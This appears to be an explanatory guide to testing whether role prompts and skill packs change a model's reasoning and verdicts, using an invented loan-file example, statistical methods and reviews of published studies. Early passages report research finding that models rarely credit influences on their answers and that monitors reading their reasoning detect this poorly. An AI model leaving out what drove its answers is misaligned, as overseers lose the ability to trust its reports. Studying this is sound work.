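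Hu and colleagues then tested whether anyone could identify the affected answers by reading a single run. Across all twelve models, the correct skill changed 34% of answers. A judge model that read the skill and the reasoning flagged 76% of runs as influenced, but only 31% of those flags were correct, no better than picking runs at random. Looking for mentions of the skill, measuring how closely the reasoning resembled it, and relying on the model's own claim did about as badly. Random changes in answers would make the task harder for any detector, but a tester still shouldn't ask a judge to decide from a loan report whether the pack drove the recommendation.

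Models also omit influences much simpler than a skill. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion present, but in no more than one of four runs without it. Although they prompted the models to name any information they had relied on, nine of the models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Training a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning made it better at doing so there, but the acknowledgments in its final answer were still no better than chance at identifying which suggestions had mattered. The tester should therefore examine the reasoning and the final report separately.

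### Why an unchanged answer doesn't prove unchanged reasoning

The term "performative use" can wrongly imply that a model's claim to have used a skill is false. GPT-5-mini answered nearly every logic puzzle correctly without a skill. Giving it the correct skill changed only 1% of its answers, although it always reported using the skill. Those reports may be false. The model may also have followed the procedure and reached the answer it would have reached anyway, or it may already have learned a similar procedure in training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

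The same is true if the model refuses Marlow's loan both with and without the credit-officer pack. Using scores and choosing files close to the bank's cutoff makes a change easier to detect, but identical scores could still come from different reasoning.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve, because a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its steps leaves the tester less to examine.

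### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's weights are public, researchers can examine its internal computation directly. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, save the output of one internal component from the first run, and insert it into the second run. If the second answer moves toward the first, that component helped cause the difference between the two answers.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, did this with personas. They gave small models multiple-choice questions and one of 16 student identities, such as "good student" or "Asian student". For a given question, the prompts differed by only one token. For ten pairs of identities, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly with the first identity and incorrectly with the second. They then copied component activations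 from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to the others.

The largest effects in the main one-billion-parameter model came from the early feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, and the middle attention layers, which move information between positions. In the first feed-forward layer, patching only the position of the identity word had almost the same effect as patching every position. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers build a representation of the identity and that the middle layers then use it to shape the answer.

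This is good evidence that a persona can influence an answer through the model's computation without appearing in any written reasoning. It is much weaker evidence of how a model reasons in a role, because the models had only one to three billion parameters and chose an answer letter immediately, so they produced no questions or criteria to observe. The overall effects were also tiny, with negative identities such as "bad student" lowering the probability of the correct answer by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. The patching covered only questions where the identity had changed the outcome. More generally, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning that patching shows a component's contribution in one setup, not the model's whole algorithm.

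Other researchers add a role directly to the model's internal state. They record its activity as it responds to prompts that encourage a persona and prompts that discourage it, then use the difference as a vector to add during later runs. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives an example in which adding an "arbiter" vector partway through made a model stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a study in which strengthening vectors for roles such as chemist and doctor improved results on tasks in those fields. Those roles are closer to the credit officer, but adding a vector might have effects that a sentence in the system prompt doesn't, and better results can come from recalling more facts as well as from reasoning differently.

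### Changing a fact or criterion and watching the answer

Most testers can't see inside the model, but they can change its input. If a report gives low cash flow as the reason to refuse Marlow, raising the cash flow in the input should make the recommendation more favorable.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried something similar with six small open models. Each model read short profiles of several candidates, such as films, and chose one. When it gave a missing fact, such as the director's date of death, as its reason for rejecting a candidate, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact to the candidate's profile and asked again. For comparison, he added an unrelated sentence of similar length to the same profile, and also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

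In one set of 387 cases, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than adding the unrelated sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (interval 1.54 to 8.26). Neither a set with other models nor a set with six candidates instead of four confirmed this. The strongest result was that the same unrelated sentence attracted more choices in the profile the model had criticized than in the other one. A loan test therefore also needs an irrelevant edit, preferably close to the fact the model cited.

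Rastogi also found that an early version of his software recorded the wrong choice in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, listing the candidate the model had rejected. That error would have produced six significant results instead of four. Sentences such as "I would not refuse this loan" could cause the same error, so someone should check a sample of the recorded verdicts against the reports.

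For Marlow, four edits would cover the main possibilities:

| Edit | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Raise cash flow from $1.2 million to $1.3 million | Whether the shortfall that the report cites affects the answer |
| Cut the largest customer's share from 40% to 10% | Whether a fact that the report doesn't cite affects the answer |
| Lower the minimum ratio in the credit-officer pack from 1.25 to 1.1 | Whether the model applies the pack's rule or one it already knew |
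| Change the year the factory was built by one year | Whether any edit at all moves the answer |

The third edit, which sets the rule's minimum to 1.1, is a better test than deleting the rule. If the model still refuses Marlow after the deletion, it may have learned a similar minimum in training. Marlow's ratio of 1.2 passes the edited rule, so if the model still treats it as a failure, it isn't applying the pack's rule.

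If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model may also have had a second sufficient reason for it. Marlow's factory is worth less than the loan, so a model may refuse the loan even after cash flow improves. Before making an edit, the tester can use a question from *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026): could changing this fact alone change the decision that the rule requires? If not, the tester should record a score instead of a verdict, or edit the collateral as well.

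A model may mention a changed fact without using it. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) instructs human coders not to count acknowledging or repeating an added item as influence. The coders look for the earliest step whose reasoning would differ without that item. They still have to guess what the model would have written, so it helps to give them the matching run without the edit.

Each version of the file needs repeated runs. Suppose the model refuses Marlow in half of its runs, whatever the file says about customers. If the tester takes one refusal, removes the customer list and runs the file four more times, there is a 31% chance that the model will refuse at most once. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, the customer list would then count as influential although it had no effect. Their factual questions probably have more stable answers than a borderline loan does. For Marlow, it's safer to run both files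 many times and compare their average scores.

Making the same edits to the evidence under both packs shows whether the packs change the model's criteria or only what it writes. Suppose the model cites dependence on one customer as a reason for caution in 70% of its growth-investor reports and 30% of its credit-officer reports. If cutting that customer's share to 10% raises the average score by 2 points under both packs, the model mentions the risk more often with the growth-investor pack but gives it the same weight.

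## Running the paired comparison, with a worked example

Marlow is only one company, and a model writes a somewhat different report on it every time. To claim that a pack changes how the model reasons about loans in general, the tester needs many files, several runs of each file under each pack, and a noise floor, which is a measure of how much runs differ when the file and pack stay the same.

### The run procedure

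Most of the decisions come before the first run, so that the results can't influence them.

1. Register the outcomes. The tester writes down what to measure, the smallest difference that would matter, the statistical tests and the number of files, and gives someone else a dated copy. The tests should be able to detect a change in the unexpected direction. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test built on the board game Ludo, telling a Claude Haiku model to "play safely" raised its capture rate in one type of position from 66% to 88%.
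2. Freeze the model and its settings. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, recorded the model version that the provider returned with every response, and set their software to stop if it changed. They also stored a hash of the list of test items before the first run.
3. Write several wordings of each pack, with the same content.
4. Put all the runs in one random order, so that an update to the model or a busy afternoon on the server affects every pack equally.
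5. Repeat each cell, meaning each combination of file and pack. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an estimated effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points between supposedly identical repetitions. It labels any result from a single run "unreplicated".
6. Log every failure with its condition.

The rule for handling failed runs should not depend on the condition, even indirectly. Suppose the credit-officer pack makes reports longer, and 8% of them hit the length limit, against 1% with the growth-investor pack. Dropping the truncated reports would remove the credit officer's longest ones, which probably contain the most questions. It's safer to keep them and analyze what the model wrote. Repeating a run is harmless if the error came before the model wrote anything. In one of their comparisons, Chettupalli and Dingari excluded 230 of 294 pairs because the provider's server was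 rejecting requests, but these errors affected both arms similarly, so they delayed the work without making the comparison invalid.

The next step is to measure the noise floor, as *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, did before comparing anything. It ran every model three times under every condition and found a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so two single runs had to differ by 1.96 × √2 × 0.70, or about 1.9 points, before the difference counted. The floor varied by condition from 1.6 to 2.2 points, so anyone running the loan test should measure it under each pack.

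Repeating one fixed prompt can understate the noise, because the exact wording of a pack is partly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues ran 150 tool-use tasks repeatedly, both unchanged and with harmless edits such as removing extra spaces. Roughly converting their published figures to a common scale, rewording changed 2.7% of results for Llama 3.1 8B and rerunning changed 0.1%. The figures were 3.4% and 1.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and both were 1.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. Wording can therefore matter more than chance, but not always, which is a reason to measure it. Chen and colleagues report that results varied 11 to 58 times as much between wordings as between reruns, but that ratio is misleading because it compares differences on single tasks with differences in the average over all 150, which are naturally much smaller.

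### Why temperature zero doesn't give identical answers

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Identical requests usually get different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

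Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is computed as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The token probabilities then shift very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the response may then differ. The tester can't control this on a commercial service, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

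Testers who run a model on their own machines can remove this source of variation. All 1,000 of He's answers were identical when the software kept the order of addition fixed. In a separate speed test, such software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar option in another serving program, which cut the number of distinct outputs in one set of 50 trials from 18 to 1. The hardware also has to stay the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which the number and type of processors changed the accuracy of reasoning models, even though the models always chose the most likely token.

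Some models don't let testers set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that the model no longer supports and OpenRouter ignores. A tester who sends "temperature 0" to this model through OpenRouter would get no error and might wrongly report that the runs used it.

Temperature zero is undesirable for most tests of packs. Suppose the recommendation on a file depends on one token, and the model favors refusal by 51% to 49%. At temperature zero it will nearly always refuse. A pack that lowers the probability of refusal to 49% will then appear to reverse the verdict, though it has changed that probability by only two percentage points. Repeated runs at the model's normal settings show the actual size of the change.

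### What a shared random seed does

A seed is a number that determines the sequence of random draws used to choose tokens. Giving both packs the same seed may not make their runs a matched pair, so a difference between the runs may not come from the pack.

Sharing a seed can reduce noise. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared models that shared the same random draws with models that each had their own. Sharing leaves the expected difference in average scores unchanged, but it changes the variance:

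variance with a shared seed = variance with separate seeds − 2 × covariance of the two scores

Suppose each model passes a task half the time. With separate seeds, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.5. If sharing a seed gives the scores a covariance of 0.15, the variance falls to 0.2, and the tester needs 40% as many runs. On real benchmarks, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer runs.

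They compared models given the same prompt, though, and their proofs cover single-token answers. Here the two packs are different prompts, and each report runs to hundreds of tokens. Once the reports diverge, the same random draw applies to different words in each, so the saving may be small.

A seed also controls only part of a run. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that it can't keep a web page unchanged, prevent a timeout or make a provider serve two requests in the same way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found occasional differences among thousands of completions from OpenAI's service, even with fixed seeds.

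Shared seeds also make counts of changed answers harder to interpret. If the model recommends lending on a file in half of its runs with either pack, 25% of pairs with separate seeds will go from lending to refusal. Zhang shows that with a shared seed, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, even though the pack has no effect in any of these cases. A shared seed may save runs, provided the tester reports it and still repeats the comparison with a new seed each time.

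### Chess moves without a noise floor

A chess study, *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?*, shows why a comparison needs a noise floor. Its design is very good in many ways. The model chose a move in each of 199 fixed positions, so an early mistake couldn't affect later decisions, and software checked every move. The model received each position with a neutral prompt and with each of three personas. Its move matched the one it chose with the neutral prompt 26.0% of the time with the aggressive persona, 17.0% with the defensive one, and 29.5% with the "beginner materialist", who cares about winning pieces.

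About 800 calls spread over 199 positions and four prompts leave one call for each combination, so nobody knows how often the neutral prompt would have produced the same move if run again. Without that rate, the difference in roughly three-quarters of the moves can't all be attributed to the personas.

The neutral prompt might not agree with itself very often. Suppose that in a typical position the model plays one move in 50% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 20%. Two neutral runs will then match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. The aggressive persona's 26% agreement would be 12 points below that noise floor, rather than 74 points below perfect agreement. If the neutral prompt agreed with itself 90% of the time, the same 26% would indicate a very large effect.

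The published figures still contain some evidence of an effect. If no persona made a difference, all three would match the neutral move about as often as the neutral prompt matches itself. But the gap between the defensive and materialist personas is 12.5 points, about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. At least one persona probably changed the moves, though we can't tell by how much, which another 199 neutral calls would have shown.

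### Sixty loan files and 1,200 runs

The loan test avoids this problem by running each file more than once in every arm. The tester prepares 60 loan files from small manufacturers and runs each file five times in each of four arms: no pack, an unrelated pack about ordering office supplies, the credit-officer pack and the growth-investor pack. This makes 60 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 runs. The tester keeps each file's evidence fixed across runs and puts the pack, if there is one, in the system prompt. Each pack has five wordings, one for each of a file's five runs.

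In every run, the model lists twelve open questions in order of importance and then recommends lending or refusal. The tester has registered four claims about the two role packs:

- They lead to a different order of questions, counting only topics that neither pack prescribes.
- The credit-officer pack raises the share of runs with a question about a delay by at least 15 percentage points.
- They lead to different verdicts, taking the majority of the five runs on each file.
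- They change the share of runs with a question about the managers by less than 10 points in either direction.

These are the invented results:

| | No pack | Unrelated pack | Credit officer | Growth investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance between two runs on the same file | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Runs with a question about a delay | 51% | 49% | 70% | 46% |
| Runs with a question about the managers | 33% | 32% | 36% | 34% |
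| Files with a majority for lending | 30 | 31 | 22 | 32 |

The distance is the edit distance between two lists of questions, divided by their length. The first row is the noise floor for question order. Even with the same pack and file, two lists differ by about 0.3.

### Testing the order of questions

For each file, there are 25 ways to pair a credit-officer run with a growth-investor run. The average distance in these pairs, over all files, is 0.48. The part that exceeds the noise floor is:

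0.48 − (0.30 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.19

If the packs made no difference, this excess would be close to zero. It could also be positive if one pack just made the lists vary more from run to run, but here the distance between runs with the same pack is almost the same for both packs. The distance between runs with the unrelated pack and runs with no pack is 0.33, an excess of 0.02, so adding a long text has little effect on the order.

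A permutation test shows whether chance could produce the excess of 0.19. Each file has ten runs with the role packs, five labeled "credit officer" and five "growth investor". The tester shuffles the ten labels within each file, recalculates the excess over all 60 files, and repeats this 9,999 times. If the packs make no difference, the excess with the real labels should be similar to those from the shuffles. If none of the shuffles reaches 0.19, the p-value is 1 in 10,000, because the total includes the real arrangement.

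Labels have to be shuffled only within each file. Some companies lead to similar questions in every run and others to very different ones, so shuffling labels between files would mix differences between companies into the test.

This test can't separate the effect of the packs from the effect of their particular wordings. If one credit-officer wording happens to mention timing, it could shift the questions on all 60 files. To check for this, the tester shuffles whole wordings, so that all 60 runs with a given wording move together. Ten wordings can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. If the real division gives the largest excess, the difference probably isn't due to a few unusual wordings.

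The tester also needs an interval for the size of the effect. One way to get it is to draw 60 files at random from the 60, allowing repeats, recalculate the excess, and do this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, which might run from 0.15 to 0.23.

### Testing the verdicts

The majority verdict is the same under both packs on 42 files and differs on the other 18. That count alone proves little, because the verdict on a borderline file can easily change by chance. The direction of the differences is more informative. In 14 of the 18 files, the model recommends lending with the growth-investor pack and refusal with the credit-officer pack, and in the other four it does the opposite.

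McNemar's test uses only the files on which the two packs led to different decisions. If neither pack favored lending more than the other, each of these 18 files would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048 / 262,144, or 0.0154. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.031. A 14 to 4 split is the least lopsided split of 18 that gives a p-value below 0.05, since 13 to 5 would give 0.096.

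The growth-investor pack leads to ten more files with a majority for lending, a difference of 17 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 30 points, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

As Zhang notes, McNemar's test assesses whether the two overall rates are equal. A nine-to-nine split would give a p-value of 1, even if the packs had truly reversed the verdict on many of those files. To test for such reversals, the tester can reuse the shuffled labels and count how often at least 18 verdicts differ by chance.

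### Several outcomes, and claims of no change

The average difference in questions about a delay is 24 points. If the differences for individual files have a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error is 28 / √60, or 3.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from 17 to 31. The whole interval is above the registered threshold of 15, so the results support the claim. Most of the gap comes from the credit-officer pack, which is 19 points above the runs with no pack, while the growth-investor pack is 5 points below them.

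Questions about the managers appear in 36% of credit-officer runs and 34% of growth-investor runs. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.5, but this doesn't show that the packs have no effect, because a test with very few files would produce a similar value even if the effect were large.

A claim of no change needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The tester registered a margin of 10 points. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of +10 or more and the other to reject −10 or less. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10. If the standard deviation between files is 24 points, the interval runs from −3 to 7, and the tester can claim that any change is smaller than 10 points. An interval from −8 to 12 would be inconclusive.

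Testing four claims gives chance four opportunities, so the p-values need a correction. Holm's method sorts them from smallest to largest and compares each with a stricter or looser limit:

| Claim | p-value | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of questions differs | 0.0001 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 |
| Manager questions change by less than 10 points | 0.006 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 |
| Delay questions rise by more than 15 points | 0.016 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 |
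| Verdicts differ | 0.031 | 0.05 |

All four claims pass, though the one about verdicts passes only narrowly. If there had been a fifth claim that clearly failed, the limit for the verdicts claim would have been 0.025, and it would have failed too. Someone who measures twenty things and reports the best four has to count all twenty, which is why the list of claims needs a date.

### Why files are the independent unit

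The 600 runs with the two role packs come from only 60 companies. Running Marlow's file another thousand times would show almost exactly how the model treats Marlow, but nothing about how it treats other manufacturers.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Treating all the attempts as independent made the confidence intervals for new problems about half as wide as they should have been. With correct intervals, the data couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in the ranking. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%.

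Those figures are for scores, whereas the loan test uses differences. Pairing removes whatever makes a file hard or easy under both packs, so the remaining variation is in how the pack's effect differs between files. Pooling the runs can then make the margin too wide or too narrow. In the delay example, it would give a margin of about 8 points, slightly more than the correct 7. The safe method is to calculate one difference for each file and analyze those 60 numbers.

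Suppose the variance of the pack's true effect between files is 0.03, and the average variance between runs of the same file and pack is 0.12. With n files and R runs per pack, the standard error of the average difference is:

√[(0.03 + 2 × 0.12 / R) / n]

For the same 600 runs with the two role packs, the tester could choose any of these designs:

| Files | Runs per pack on each file | Margin of error |
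| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 15 | 9.4 points |
| 60 | 5 | 7.1 points |
| 150 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| 300 | 1 | 5.9 points |

With 20 files, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of 7.6 points. More files always improve precision, but someone has to prepare them. With these variances and four arms, five runs per cell is best if a new file costs about 12 times as much as a run. A single run per cell would also leave the tester unable to measure the noise floor. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the variances, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

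### Choosing the number of files and keeping to it

A standard formula gives the number of files needed:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × s / d]²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between files, estimated from the pilot, and d is the gap between the effect the tester expects and the threshold it has to exceed. 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of success if the expected effect is real. For delay questions, with s = 0.28, an expected effect of 25 points and a threshold of 15, the test needs 62 files, slightly more than the example has. If the tester expects an effect of only 20 points, it needs 246.

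Tests of whether skills improve results need similar numbers. Chettupalli and Dingari resampled the SkillsBench results and estimated that certifying the median helpful skill takes 56 task variants (interval 31 to 75). The benchmark has only 18 paired results per skill. The estimate is optimistic because it includes only skills that had appeared to help, and because it treats results from 18 combinations of model and software as if they came from 18 variants of a task. It is also based on pass rates, so it is only a rough guide for tests of reasoning.

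Once the number is fixed, the tester should not check the results early. If someone calculates a p-value after every file and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, each check is another chance for a false alarm. In simulations by Chettupalli and Dingari, repeating a test after every variant led to approval of useless skills 20.0% to 34.5% of the time, and the lowest rate was for a slightly harmful skill. Checking a 95% interval after every ten variants gave false approvals 9.7% to 19.9% of the time. Running the same kind of test once, at a sample size fixed in advance, kept the rate close to the intended 5%.

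A tester who needs to stop early can use a betting test, as Chettupalli and Dingari do. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each variant, bets part of the money that the skill will help. If the skill is useless, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results. To detect a 10-point improvement with 80% power, the betting test needed 148 variants on average, compared with 137 for the fixed design. When the skill was useless, the betting test needed 227, while the fixed design still needed 137.

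### What each pattern of results permits

These conclusions assume pinned evidence, several wordings of each pack and enough files for narrow intervals.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
| --- | --- |
| The role packs differ from each other, and the unrelated pack matches no pack | The content of the role packs changed the outcome. Separating the role from the procedure takes further control packs. |
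| All three packs differ from no pack in the same way | Adding a long text is probably enough to cause the change. |
| Both role packs differ from the other two arms but are equivalent to each other | Something the role packs share, such as the subject of lending, matters more than which role the model has. |
| The role packs differ only on topics they prescribe | The model follows the packs' instructions. |
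| The order of questions differs, and the verdicts are equivalent | The packs changed the inquiry without changing the outcome by more than the margin. |
| The verdicts differ, and the questions and fitted weights are equivalent | The bar for lending probably moved. |
| The difference depends on one or two wordings | The wording had an effect, and the role may have had none. |
| Runs with different packs differ no more than runs with the same pack | The test found no change. A claim of no change also needs the interval to lie inside the registered margin. |
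| The interval includes both zero and the smallest difference that matters | The test is inconclusive and needs more files. |

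## What published comparisons have found

Few published studies record enough to distinguish these patterns. Most measure accuracy, the share of questions or tasks a model gets right, or quality, usually as rated by another model. The studies that come closest to measuring reasoning structure are some recent ones that examine traces or score specific behaviors.

### Personas and the quality of open-ended answers

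*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (November 2026) has the broadest recent results. The researchers collected requests in which real users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and wrote two versions of each, one with the role and one without. Both versions included the same one to three constraints, such as a forbidden word or an exact number of sentences. Software checked whether each answer met all its constraints, and a judge model scored other qualities from 1 to 5, including expert depth, which covers priorities, trade-offs and edge cases.

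| Model | Change in answers meeting all constraints | Expert depth, no persona | Expert depth, persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −25 points | 2.56 | 3.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27 points | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27 points | 2.93 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | −29 points | 3.24 | 4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20 points | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29 points | 3.28 | 3.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30 points | 1.99 | 2.04 |
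| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17 points | 3.26 | 3.25 |

The persona lowered every model's compliance with the constraints by 17 to 30 points. Adjusting for length left the drop almost unchanged, so longer answers don't explain it. Compliance fell most for constraints on the body of the answer, such as required keywords and length limits, and least for titles and section labels. In the loan test, a role might therefore make the model ignore the request for exactly twelve questions, so the tester should check how often each pack produces a list of the wrong length.

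The results for expert depth are less consistent. Scores rose by about one point in the Qwen models, which the researchers report as roughly 20 percentage points, but did not rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude and the largest Qwen model started with almost the same score, so room for improvement doesn't explain the difference.

The choice of judge might explain some of it. The judge was the largest Qwen model, and the researchers had three other models rescore 200 pairs of its own answers. Scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 showed gains of 0.37 and 0.28, but those from Claude Opus 4.8 showed a gain of only 0.05. The original judge's scores showed a gain of 0.35 on these pairs, about a third of its result for the full set, so the size of the gain is uncertain even with the same judge. The researchers didn't have other judges rescore Claude's answers.

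Some of the extra depth also comes from longer answers. When the researchers compared only pairs of Qwen answers of similar length, the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.46.

Another limitation is that each request became a conversation of up to five turns with a simulated user. At the first request, the two conditions differed only in the role. After that, the simulated user replied to what the model had written, so the conversations diverged. The simulated user was also given the persona in both conditions, so its replies could have hinted at the role to a model that hadn't been given one. Scores that include later turns therefore don't isolate the role's effect on how a model handles identical evidence.

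One pair of answers suggests that a role can change how a model structures its reasoning. The request was for Python code to detect, predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, it also dealt with the small number of sepsis cases in the data, and warned that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. But the researchers picked this pair as an illustration, and the warning about fluids is more typical of a doctor than a data scientist. It may have come from a general tendency to elaborate.

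In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles. The model answered each question under four conditions: with no role, with a generic line such as "You are an expert economist", with a longer role prompt that a search had picked from a collection, and with the prompt that another model chose as the best of the search results. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six qualities of each answer from 1 to 5.

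The average rating barely changed, from 4.39 without a role to 4.38 in the fourth condition, but expert depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Xiao and colleagues had designed the longer prompts to encourage professional terminology, so some of the lost clarity came from following the prompts. The generic line also raised depth, to 3.82, and lowered clarity less, to 4.72.

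The results also depended on the type of question. On requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the fourth condition averaged 4.40, compared with 4.38 without a role. On requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates reduces inflation, it averaged 4.32, compared with 4.44. A lending recommendation is closer to advice, but these ratings don't show whether the model would use different criteria to make one.

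### Personas and accuracy

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, report some much larger effects. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks of math, common sense and reading comprehension, using prompts that assigned a role, such as mathematician, and asked the model to think step by step. The largest gain was 44 percentage points. The role prompts beat both prompts without a role in about two-thirds of the model-benchmark pairs.

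This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Khan and colleagues report only the best role prompt for each combination. For the open models, the main comparison tried two roles, each in three positions, so it compared the best of six role prompts with two prompts without a role. If the roles had no effect and all eight scores varied only by chance, one of the six role prompts would score highest 75% of the time. The study also has no paired significance tests for individual combinations.

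The same problem affects part of its test of wording. Changing "expert" to "amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 comparisons, but each comparison started from the best-scoring prompt, so almost any change would tend to lower the score. Stronger evidence is that "amateur" did worse than two other rewordings in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Starting from the best-scoring prompt can't explain that difference, so the word probably had a real effect on these models.

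Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, question whether role prompts are useful. They gave six open models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with and without the role of an expert in the subject. Qwen3-4B did better with the role in 27 subjects and worse in 26, about what chance would produce. The larger Qwen3-32B did better in 34 and worse in 14, but its overall accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 85.6%. The language of the role prompt could matter much more than the role. Llama 3 8B scored 61.1% without a role, 61.8% with an English role prompt and 33.3% with the same prompt in Khmer.

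Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a role helps only if the model understands what the role involves. When they gave Qwen3-4B longer descriptions of the role in seven subjects where it had done badly, its scores mostly recovered. In college physics, a deficit of 7% disappeared. But some recovery was likely anyway, because they had picked the subjects for their poor results. The study also recorded only the most probable answer option, so there was no written reasoning to show whether the model's approach changed.

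Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement among these studies. A role can affect a multiple-choice score only by changing which option the model picks, but in an open-ended task it can also change what the answer includes. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* cites an experiment in which expert personas improved performance on tasks that depend on how a model responds to people and worsened it on tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

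Results also depend on the model, as the contrast between Claude and Qwen shows, and on the controls. Reporting the best of several role prompts makes roles look more useful, while averaging over different qualities can make them look useless. Xiao and colleagues also cite research on demographic personas, such as age or gender, in which results depended heavily on the prompt's wording and the evaluation's design. None of these studies recorded the order of a model's questions or estimated its criteria, so they leave the main question about roles open.

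### SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench

The evidence that skill packs improve results is stronger. The most widely used test is SkillsBench, in which agents complete tasks such as comparing financial filings or detecting network intrusions, and software checks the results. Li and colleagues published the first version in February 2026. Li and colleagues later replaced it with a version that uses other tasks and models:

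| | First version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Pass rate with skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Tasks on which skills lowered the pass rate | 16 | 13 |

Both the tasks and the models changed between versions, so the higher pass rates don't show how much agents improved. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the page for the public release, gives another set of scores for 24 combinations, recalculated in June 2026. These scores leave out runs that hit the time limit. The later paper counts such a run as a failure if no valid replacement exists, so the page's scores shouldn't be mixed with the figures in the table.

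The average gain in the later version was 16.6 points, ranging from 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. This average is probably larger than it would be on a random sample of tasks, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare agents, but the average can't be used to estimate how often skills help.

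Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control text of equal length, so some of the gain could come from the extra context. In three configurations, they also asked agents to write their own skills. Pass rates with these skills were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills, while the curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Adding just any procedure is therefore not enough to produce the gain. But this isn't a clean control either, because writing the skills took effort away from the tasks, and the agents sometimes failed to find what they had written.

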